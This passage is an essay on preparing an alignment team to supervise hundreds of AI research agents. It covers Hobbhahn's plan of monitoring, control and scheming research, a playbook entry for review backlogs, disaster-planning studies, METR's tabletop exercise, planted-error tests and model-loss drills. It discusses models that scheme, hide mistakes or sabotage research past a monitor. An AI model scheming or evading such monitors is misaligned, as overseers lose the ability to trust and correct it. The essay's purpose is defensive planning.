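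Under these assumptions, Hobbhahn looks for the minimum that has to go right. The model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) must be safe from theft, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming successfully. Hobbhahn sorts the work into two layers. The first contains monitoring, control, security, tests and a much better understanding of scheming, and any plan without them would very likely end in catastrophe. The second contains interpretability research, a stronger safety culture and more openness about the company's plans. Hobbhahn compares this approach to asking for brakes on a car before anyone has considered seat belts or airbags.

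One part of the plan is already close to a playbook entry. If models reason in readable text that accurately reflects why they act, the main defense is to monitor that text, with control techniques as the backup. If they don't, control techniques become the main defense and monitoring becomes the backup. OpenAI can rely less and less on its models' written reasoning, so some safety teams may already need to make this switch.

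Hobbhahn is open about the plan's weaknesses. The plan combines several defenses without checking whether they would all fail in the same situations, and it doesn't state how much risk the company would accept. It is also inconsistent. Hobbhahn would accept a model that is up to five times as expensive to run in high-stakes uses if that keeps its reasoning readable, but a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might refuse to pay for that too.

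The first commenter on the post said that assuming governments won't act in time is reasonable, but that it leaves out the work that could make them act, or act well. That work includes demonstrating dangerous abilities, having people practice explaining the risks to senior officials, writing detailed proposals for a government that suddenly becomes concerned, and planning what the trailing companies should do if one gets far ahead.

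This is a good objection, because pessimism is cautious only for some purposes. A pessimistic assumption about whether defenses are strong enough leaves a team with some margin if it turns out to be false. But if the team uses the same assumption to decide what work to skip, it can be unprepared when conditions are better than expected. For example, if Amodei's proposed waiting period for much stronger models became law, a team that had planned for no help from governments would gain two or three months and might not know how to use them. To prepare for this, a team can write next to each pessimistic assumption one thing it would do if the assumption proved false.

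### One complete entry

Each entry in a playbook needs a trigger condition, the assumptions behind it, an owner, an action, a stopping rule and an expiry date. The first entry for the team of twelve will most likely be about review. *How to do alignment research at scale* calls researchers' attention the binding constraint on the whole system, and estimates that alignment has perhaps 30 highly productive researchers.

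The sample below uses the team's existing division of work. The judges read the results that are hard to check and could do serious harm, and they can read eight of these a day.

| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Condition | At the end of three working days in a row, more than 16 hard-to-check, high-harm results are waiting for a judge |
| Assumptions | Judges have 12 hours a day for these results (from their calendars). A reading takes 90 minutes (a guess). Judges catch at least half of the errors that the team plants (tested monthly). Agents can't yet replace a judge (tested with each new model) |
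| Owner | One named judge and one named deputy, either of whom can stop agents without asking anyone |
| Action | That day, pause enough groups to cut new results of this kind to four a day. Paused groups save their records, then compare other groups' reports with the logs. Judges don't shorten their readings, and nobody uses an unread result to train a model |
| Stopping rule | When eight or fewer results are waiting on two days in a row, restart groups until new results reach eight a day. If the backlog hasn't shrunk after three days, the owner goes to the person who answers for decisions |
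| Expiry date | Three months after the team signs it, or when the agents switch to a new model, whichever is sooner |

Suppose these results rise from eight a day to 12. The backlog grows by four a day and passes 16 on the fifth day, so the condition is met on the seventh, with 28 results waiting. The owner pauses eight groups, or 40 agents. Judges then read eight results a day while four arrive, so the backlog falls to eight on the fifth day of the pause and four on the sixth, and some of the groups can restart. Without the pause, the backlog would have reached 108 after another 20 working days.

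The whole team has agreed to this move in advance, so the owner can act within the hour instead of waiting for a second signature.

The condition has to be something people can count. If it were "when agents produce too much," the team would argue every week about whether it had been met. But counting the backlog gives judges a reason to skim, perhaps without noticing, because faster reading keeps the backlog down. To guard against this, the entry fixes the reading time and has the team plant errors.

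The entry's expiry date depends on how fast agents improve. Africa considered time horizons that double every 90 days at the fastest and every seven months at the slowest. Over three months, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.3 to 2, and the entry's numbers might still be accurate. Over a year, time horizons would grow by a factor of 3 to 17.

Ordinary emergency plans have many of the same parts. *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), a guide from the US disaster agency FEMA, has separate sections for planning assumptions, responsibilities and maintenance. An expiry date is stricter than a maintenance schedule because an entry lapses if nobody renews it. The owner's right to stop agents shouldn't lapse with the entry, or the team could have a growing backlog and nobody allowed to act.

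### Plans that only reassure

A neat table can make a team feel more prepared than it is. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied company and government plans for oil spills, nuclear accidents and nuclear war, and called many of them "fantasy documents". These documents reassure the public and the organization itself, but they have no basis in experience and can't guide anyone in an emergency.

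The University of Chicago Press's *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* describes how Clarke arrived at the idea. After an Exxon tanker hit a well-known rock off Alaska in 1989, Clarke went to Valdez, the town at the end of the oil pipeline. Its library had a plan for a nuclear attack on the town but none for a large oil spill.

The oil industry had plans, and claimed it could deal with a spill of 200,000 barrels (8.4 million gallons). In one breakdown of 4,000 barrels, 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 1,000, another 1,000 would disperse, and 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover 1,500. The industry thus expected to recover about 63% of the oil. Clarke would call 20% a success, and says no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered that much.

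According to Clarke, the planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a cleanup can work, and applied them almost unchanged to huge spills. The government approved the plans without demanding realistic tests. Guillén's (2001) review of the book describes the same pattern at electrical utilities, which based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for natural disasters. An organization that treats an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one makes a danger it knows very little about sound like an acceptable risk.

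An alignment team could easily do the same. It has experience with small groups of agents that are probably not scheming, and it might plan for hundreds of much more capable ones by scaling up its current numbers. The sample entry has this flaw, since its 90-minute reading time is a guess. The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues needed several days to grade one paper properly. If a reading takes ten hours, the judges finish only 1.2 results a day, and the backlog grows by almost three a day even after the owner pauses eight groups. The stopping rule would at least expose this within three days.

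It is less clear whether fantasy documents do harm or are merely useless. Guillén finds Clarke undecided, but suspects that they make things worse, because people who believe in a plan become less vigilant and put less effort into prevention. Learning from failure doesn't reliably solve the problem. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that the reports organizations write after a disaster are often fantasy documents too, and mainly prove that someone in authority has done something.

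Clarke doesn't conclude that planning is pointless, and the book includes disasters in which realistic plans reduced the damage. Eriksson and McConnell, in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, argue that the quality of a plan doesn't determine the quality of the response, because so much of what shapes a response can't be foreseen. They still value planning, but advise people to expect less of it and be slower to blame the planners. This partly answers Clarke, but it also means that a team whose crisis goes well can't take that as proof that its playbook was good.

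Planning seems to help even when the plan is wrong, but only if the people who plan are the people who will act. FEMA says that plans are not scripts, and that the planning process and the relationships it creates are just as important as the document. It presents this as a lesson from research and practice and doesn't say how large the benefit is. In the team of twelve, a judge and an infrastructure engineer who have already argued about who may stop 40 agents will settle the next case faster, even if it is very different from the one they planned for. If a policy department writes the playbook to satisfy a regulator, the researchers gain neither a usable plan nor a working relationship.

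Eriksson (2010), in *Preparing for Preparedness*, studied how Swedish municipalities plan for crises and found that it is almost never possible to follow a plan completely, so planners should prepare people to improvise. The storm of 2005 cut off power to 340,000 homes, and few of the affected regions had planned for anything like it. Sweden's crisis system relies partly on the rule that whoever is responsible for something in normal times stays responsible in a crisis, and that the work stays organized in the same way as far as possible. This rule would also suit an alignment team, and it gives the team of twelve a reason to adopt its new roles well before crunch time, so that nobody has to learn a new job during it.

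None of these replies justifies a plan whose numbers have no basis. Brown and Eriksson (2008), in *A plan for (certain) failure*, accept that plans serve to reassure organizations as well as policymakers and the public, and explore how to make them more realistic. One way is to give the source of each assumption, as the sample entry does. If most of a playbook's assumptions are guesses, the team knows what to measure next, and rehearsals can supply some of the missing experience.

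### What lasts and what expires

Nobody knows which future will happen, so it makes sense to start with preparations that would be useful in many of them. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd applies a similar test to the whole field, looking for actions that help, or at least do no harm, under many different views of AI, and then for the most neglected of those actions.

Complete records pass this test easily. If agents turn out to be trustworthy, later agents can learn from the records, and if they don't, the records may be the only evidence of what went wrong. A team also can't create them afterward. Infrastructure that limits what agents can reach and stops them reliably is useful whether progress is fast or slow, although people have to keep testing it against stronger models. Clear decision rights last longest because they don't depend on what any model can do. A team still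 needs to know who can stop a run, who can close a project and who decides when those people are away.

Other preparations are likely to become outdated with the next model, such as detailed prompts, fixed workflows, recommended tools, estimates of how long a review takes and lists of tasks that only people can do. Monitors that depend on readable reasoning may become outdated just as quickly. Tests are somewhere in between, since a good definition of deception can stay useful across many models, but specific questions become less useful as agents tune their methods to them.

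A team might also defer some questions until it has far more labor. If agents will soon do 100 times as much work on a question as people could do now, today's work on it hardly matters. A commenter on *Which questions can’t we punt?* replied that this argument is much weaker if the labor might not come. If the chance that it comes is 50%, work done now still has about half the value it would have if no such labor were coming, which may make it worth doing.

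Hobbhahn suggests a compromise, without having thought it through in detail. Researchers who expect agents soon could stop running most experiments themselves and write 100 project proposals for agents to carry out later. The company's leaders are unlikely to assign agents to projects they don't believe in, so part of the job is to win their support early. The proposed methods will probably become outdated fastest, since the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment did about as well with their own ideas. Each proposal should therefore concentrate on the question and how to judge the answer.

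## How such plans are tested

A rehearsal can replace some of a playbook's guesses with experience. The fullest published rehearsal of research with much stronger agents is a tabletop exercise that METR ran in early 2026, which Kwa described that March. In a tabletop exercise, people act out their own jobs in an imagined situation run by a game master. METR expected that by late 2027 its staff might not be able to keep up with new models without AI help, and it didn't want to work out how to use that help at the last minute.

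### Two imagined days at METR

A manager and two researchers played themselves for two hours, with their real priorities at the time. They pretended to have agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours, when the best real agents had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR roughly expected 200-hour agents to exist in 12 to 18 months. All other technology in the game was from February 2026, so the players used the imagined agents to study the agents that existed then, and they still had to email people and wait for answers.

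Kwa, the game master, set the agents' abilities in advance. On tasks that a test can score, they succeeded half the time if the task would take a person 200 hours, and 80% of the time if it would take 40 hours. They worked twice as fast as the fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote as well as a new METR employee, provided they had the relevant background. Kwa decided how well they had done on work that is harder to check.

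Each turn covered half a day and took 15 minutes, five for a team meeting and ten to simulate about five hours of work. The players filled in a shared spreadsheet with what they and their agents did each hour. The game master read along, asked the players to explain their moves, and judged the results partly from how long similar jobs had taken METR's staff. An earlier version of the game scored each task for messiness and rolled for success, but this was too slow with three players making 16 or more moves each.

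The group completed four turns, or two simulated days. Meetings, discussion and choosing goals took up most of the two hours, leaving 40 minutes for simulating the work itself. Afterward, most people estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they really did in February 2026, doing one to two weeks' work in two simulated days.

### What slowed the players down

The players had no time to develop an idea before an agent built it. Instead of thinking for days, they could get a rough version in a couple of hours and then revise it. People spent their time understanding the results when a task was easy for the agents, and checking them when it was near the limit of the agents' ability. By the second day, one player, Nate Rush, was fully occupied with understanding what the other two players' agents had built.

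Nights were valuable because an agent could do perhaps 200 hours' worth of human work before morning. But this worked only for tasks that needed no guidance, such as maximizing a well-defined score, so the players had to plan their projects to have such a task ready each evening. The team of twelve could leave agents improving the sabotage monitor overnight and save the study of training for the day. It should still expect some overnight tasks to fail. If three agents each attempt a 200-hour task with a 50% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 0.5^3, or about 13%.

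Choosing what to do also became harder. When agents can carry out ideas almost as fast as people describe them, it may make sense to try the best three at once instead of only the best one. The projects then become more complicated and harder to manage, even with good AI-written summaries.

Feedback was the other limit. Tom Cunningham, another player, spent the game writing down goals and commenting on drafts, and compared the job to running a university laboratory. Laboratory heads often lack time to follow detailed arguments, so students have little reason to check those arguments, and the laboratory can end up publishing superficial papers. Cunningham was less worried about agents, because checking their work can take little effort. This view seems too optimistic for alignment research, since rerunning an experiment doesn't catch faults of interpretation like those in Fujimura's. Cunningham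 also expected junior staff to struggle to contribute.

Kwa sketched how a future project might go if execution became almost instant. In the sketch, METR tests whether several models can use a shared notepad to sabotage research while a monitor watches them.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| A person develops ideas and writes a design | 2 days |
| An agent builds the tests, the training experiment and the infrastructure | 3 hours |
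| Beth Barnes, who leads METR, gives provisional approval | 2 days |
| Agents test and retrain public models, people fix broken tasks and check results, and METR waits for access to an unreleased model | 10 days |
| An agent analyzes the results and drafts a report | 1 hour |
| Agents test the unreleased and retrained models | 2 days |
| A person reads what those models did | 2 days |
| An agent revises the analysis | 1 hour |
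| A person and an agent write the post | 2 days |
| METR's leaders review it | 5 days |
| The company that made the unreleased model reviews it | 14 days |
| An agent makes the changes | 2 hours |
| METR's leaders review it again | 3 days |

The project takes about 42 days, and agents work for only about eight hours of that, not counting the time to run the tests. Kwa puts everything else at about 1,000 hours, including nights and weekends, which is a ratio of well over 100 to 1. Counting six 40-hour weeks instead, the ratio is still 30 to 1.

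Review and approval take 24 of the 42 days. Faster agents would save at most eight hours, while a company that agreed to finish its review in seven days instead of 14 would save a week. In 2024 the building step would have taken more than two weeks, so cutting it to three hours shortens the project from about 56 days to 42, making it 1.3 times as fast. Some of the other steps would also have been slower in 2024, but much of a three- to fivefold gain would have to come from running several projects at once. An alignment team inside a company might avoid the 14-day outside review, though it would probably have to wait for its own managers.

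To reduce waiting, the players suggested that researchers start long experiments before knowing whether the project needs them. They also suggested that agents predict the results of an experiment or a reviewer's comments, so that people could fix the obvious problems before asking for a real review. The game master guessed that an agent with every document Barnes has written could anticipate at least half of Barnes's feedback. Nobody tested this in the game, and a team that relied on such predictions could end up with work that satisfies the agent but not the reviewer.

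### What the speed-up estimate is worth

The imagined agents had a time horizon about 17 times as long as the real ones, and Kwa took the low end of the players' estimates, a speed-up of three. If speed-up grows as a fixed power of the horizon, then

17^x = 3, so x = log 3 / log 17 ≈ 0.39

With this exponent, doubling the horizon makes a team about 1.3 times as fast (2^0.39). A planner could use the rule to turn forecasts of time horizons into forecasts of research speed, but it depends on one guess by a few people about two imagined days. Kwa warns that optimism may have skewed the guess and considers the other findings more interesting.

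The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. METR's tests include few long tasks, and many of the human times for them are guesses. The table shows how the exponent changes.

| Real horizon in February 2026 | Exponent if the speed-up is 3 | Exponent if the speed-up is 5 |
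|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 12 hours | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 66 hours | 0.99 | 1.45 |

At the lowest exponent, a tenfold longer horizon doubles a team's speed. At the highest, it makes the team 28 times as fast.

A single exponent may not exist. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from two minutes to 30. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes the relationship was close to regular, so the finding is mainly a reason not to apply the rule to much shorter horizons.

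A more serious problem is that the game master decided what the agents could do on hard-to-check work, so the exercise can't show how good agents will be at it. A commenter thought the game master's assumption could change the conclusions. They had been letting Claude Opus run experiments with only high-level guidance, and often found very poor decisions in the details that weren't visible in the final output. Finding and fixing these took up much of the time saved.

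The players could easily have overlooked the time it takes to find and fix agents' mistakes, because they only imagined the mistakes. Suppose they did six days' work in two, but finding and fixing real agents' hidden mistakes would have taken two more days. The speed-up would then be 1.5 instead of 3, and the exponent about 0.14.

### How the assumption compares with real agents

METR published new measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months. Real agents would then match the imagined ones around the end of July 2027, near the late end of METR's original forecast. But most of the human times in the new task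 set are estimates.

Agents do much worse on work people assign in their ordinary jobs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The game's imagined agents completed 80% of 40-hour tasks. Naam estimates that real agents reach that success rate on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and, after adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. These figures aren't directly comparable with the game's, which described tidy tasks, but they suggest that a team shouldn't plan its week around results from tidy tasks.

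In the most relevant test, for the November update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to do METR's own job by designing AI evaluations it could use in its research. METR's staff judged none of them good enough. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. The imagined project's division of work, in which a person writes the design and an agent builds it, still looks sensible.

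Kwa also wanted to play a version with a 50-hour time horizon to help METR plan its next quarter. Agents' time horizons are now so close to 50 hours that a team could learn more from working with real agents for a week. METR's other ideas included a monthly game that rotates among its teams and a version about AI research. The AI research version would be the most useful to an alignment team.

### Trial weeks with real agents

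In a trial week, a team follows its playbook with the agents it already has. Unlike a tabletop exercise, a trial week produces real bugs, interruptions and misleading reports. The nearest published example is Hong's test at Epoch AI, but it measured what models could do alone, not how well a team could work with them.

The team of twelve could run a trial with 150 of its 300 agents. In crunch time, each of its four projects would have 75 agents in 15 groups, and one judge per project would review about 15 results a day. The trial could run two projects at that size, each with one judge, so each judge would have a full crunch-time workload. At about $4 an hour per agent, the rate in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 150 agents working eight hours a day for ten working days would cost $48,000, plus the GPUs.

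The team can also use the two projects to test whether the new roles help. One project uses the new roles for the first week while the other keeps its old way of working, and then they swap. A judge from outside both projects reads the findings without knowing which arrangement produced them. The team counts the findings that hold up, because asking people how fast they felt would repeat the main weakness of METR's estimate. With only two projects, a small difference could be luck, so only a large one should persuade anyone.

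A trial can't show how stronger agents will behave. It will also miss problems that take months to appear, such as a false theory that spreads through a hundred papers. It works best for what the team can measure now, such as how long a reading takes or how often agents need human help. The team should record these separately for each kind of work, because an average can hide large differences. At OpenAI, according to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

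### Planted errors

Errors planted to measure how many the judges catch should resemble real ones. For example, one report might give only the best of ten identical runs, and another might conclude that an idea doesn't work after one test on artificial data. Someone who isn't a judge keeps a sealed list of the planted reports so that the team can remove them all before anyone acts on them.

One planted report each working day gives about 20 a month, which is a fairly small sample. If judges catch ten of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from 27% to 73%. The playbook entry on review backlogs assumes that judges catch at least half, but judges who catch exactly half in the long run would still catch fewer than ten in 41% of months.

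It would be better to set off the alarm at five or fewer catches out of 20. Judges with a true catch rate of 50% would set it off about 2% of the time. Judges with a true catch rate of 25% would set it off in 62% of months, so the alarm would still miss a serious problem more than a third of the time. Combining results from several months would give a clearer answer, if the agents don't change too much in the meantime.

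A judge who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The team should therefore also plant sound results that careful readers have already confirmed, and count how many the judges reject. The test may still overstate how well the judges normally perform, because judges who know about the exercise may read more suspiciously than usual.

### Replaying past decisions

In a replay, the team picks a past date, gathers what people knew then, and works out what they would have done if they had followed the playbook. This is easiest when a trigger depends on something people can count. For example, the team could apply the backlog trigger to six months of logs to see on which days it would have stopped agents, and whether the judges were falling behind on those days. It could also change the threshold and repeat the test within minutes.

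Judgments are harder to replay because everybody involved knows what happened next. People who joined the team later make better subjects, though they may have heard about the outcome. Nobody can know how the rejected choice would have turned out, either, such as what a project closed in June would have produced with another two months.

Written forecasts make it easier to judge a plan in hindsight. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March, Cotra already thought this forecast was much too conservative, and METR's November figure of about a working week is at the top of that range. A team that had timed its preparations to the 24-hour forecast would have been late. Because Cotra wrote down the percentiles, a planner can see that this was a moderate miss within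 the predicted range, not a complete surprise, and ask whether the plan would have coped with the 80th percentile.

### Losing a model without warning

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models came back on July 1. A group that depended on them would have lost 13 weekdays, or a tenth of a six-month window, and wouldn't have known on the first day whether the interruption would last a week or a year.

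An alignment team might also have to stop using a model because it caught the model scheming. That would be worse in one respect, since the team would have to suspect everything the model had already produced.

In a simple drill for either case, the people who maintain the infrastructure block the team's main model for a day without warning the others. They record which groups stop, how long those groups need to start again on another company's model, and whether the old instructions and tests still work. They also ask for a list of every unfinished result that the blocked model was involved in, and if nobody can produce it by evening, the team's records aren't good enough.

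The drill would expose a flaw in the backlog entry, which expires when the agents switch to a new model. A forced switch would cancel the entry on the day the team was most likely to need it. The team could fix this by keeping the entry active for two weeks after any switch.

Replacing a model can also weaken review. Suppose a team uses one company's model for its workers and another's for its reviewers. If it loses the workers' model, the obvious substitute is the one the reviewers use, and the team would then need a third model, or more reading by people, to keep its reviews independent. A team also learns little from one day without a model about how it would be working in the third week, by which time people may have lost track of their projects or drifted into easier work.

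### Whether exercises improve later performance

Emergency services have rehearsed for decades, but researchers can rarely check whether it helped, because major disasters are rare and unpredictable. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) examines a case where they could. In March 2017, health organizations in Manchester, England, held two one-day exercises on a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. On May 22, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena and left 116 needing hospital treatment.

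One of the exercises was a tabletop discussion for 108 people, mostly commanders, about two simultaneous incidents with around 400 casualties. The other simulated a bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport in real time, with 187 casualties. Between August and December 2017, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded to that year's terrorist attacks. They received 86 replies, 79 from people who had responded in Manchester, and interviewed 21 of those people by telephone.

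Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who hadn't. They said they were more confident in their own roles and that coordination was better because people kept to the plan they had practiced. Some adapted the plan during the response or helped colleagues who had missed the exercises. They also stressed how much it helped to have practiced recently.

The study's design is too weak to justify Skryabina and colleagues' claim that this is "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. Participants judged their own performance months later. They weren't randomly assigned to the exercises, and the tabletop group consisted mainly of commanders, who may have been better prepared to begin with. Staff who thought the exercises had helped may also have been more willing to answer the survey. The study compared people's accounts of the response and did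 not compare patient survival with and without the training.

The wider literature has similar gaps. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 papers and calls exercises an excellent tool, but says organizations still need to evaluate them more rigorously. Skryabina and colleagues distinguish four things an evaluation can measure: whether people liked the training, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterward, and whether the results improved. METR's players rated their game 9, 9 and "11/10", which shows that they liked it, and their observations provide some evidence of what they learned.

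Manchester was also close to the best case for a rehearsal. The real attack came two months after the practice one, resembled it and required the same plan. An alignment team would be rehearsing for a months-long period unlike anything anyone has experienced. Rehearsing would probably still give the team clearer roles and faster decisions, but the team has less reason to expect that a particular problem it imagines will occur.

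According to the same literature, exercises run in real time and under pressure have revealed errors that discussions missed, which is a reason for the team to test its playbook with more than a tabletop game. The literature also reports that organizations often identify the same lessons in one exercise after another because nobody makes the needed changes.

### A test protocol for the team of twelve

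The team could run all five tests in a month. It writes down beforehand which results would change the plan, and someone outside the team decides whether those results occurred. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Test | Time | Result that changes the plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Half a day | Two people claim the same decision, or nobody does | Name one owner and a deputy before the trial weeks |
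| Trial weeks | Two weeks, two projects, 75 agents each | A proper reading of a hard-to-check, high-harm result takes two hours on average, not 90 minutes | Cut these results from eight a day to six |
| Planted errors | One flawed report each working day, plus ten sound ones over the month | Judges catch five or fewer of 20 | Stop using agents' hard-to-check findings to train models until the judges improve |
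| Replay | One afternoon, three people | A trigger would have fired only after people had already changed course | Lower the threshold and count the extra false alarms |
| Loss of a model | One day, without warning | The eight groups doing the riskiest work aren't running on another model by evening | Keep a tested substitute ready for each group |

In the tabletop exercise, the game master should come from outside the team and roll dice in secret to decide which agents' results are wrong. Every report looks fine at first, and players can find a hidden mistake only by spending simulated time on a check. If five agents each report a finished 40-hour task and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 67% chance that at least one is. Players must therefore choose what to read, as they would in reality. This design corrects the main weakness of METR's game, although someone still has to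 choose the odds of an error.

The game master can also introduce events that the playbook is supposed to cover. For example, the monitor might detect sabotage by an agent while the person accountable for decisions is on a plane, or the company's forecasters might put the chance that crunch time has begun at 30%, so the team has to apply its own rule for false alarms.

The team can use a method from disaster training to check whether people learned anything. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* describes a study by Syahirul Alim and colleagues, who tested participants' knowledge before and after an exercise, scored their skills with a checklist during it, and interviewed them. Each of the twelve could answer ten questions before the game, such as who may close a project and how long a paused group keeps its records, and answer them again a month later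 to show what they still remember.

The tests take about 30 person-days, including preparing and reading planted reports but excluding the trial weeks, which produce ordinary research. That is an eighth of the team's month, counting the day without the model as entirely lost. The team could repeat the short tests every three months and whenever it adopts a much stronger model. It assigns each fault to someone, sets a date for fixing it, and begins the next round by retesting the old faults.

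If neither project produces more sound findings under the new roles than under the old ones during the trial weeks, the team should return to its old way of working but keep the records and the right to stop agents. It should try the reorganization again when the agents are better.
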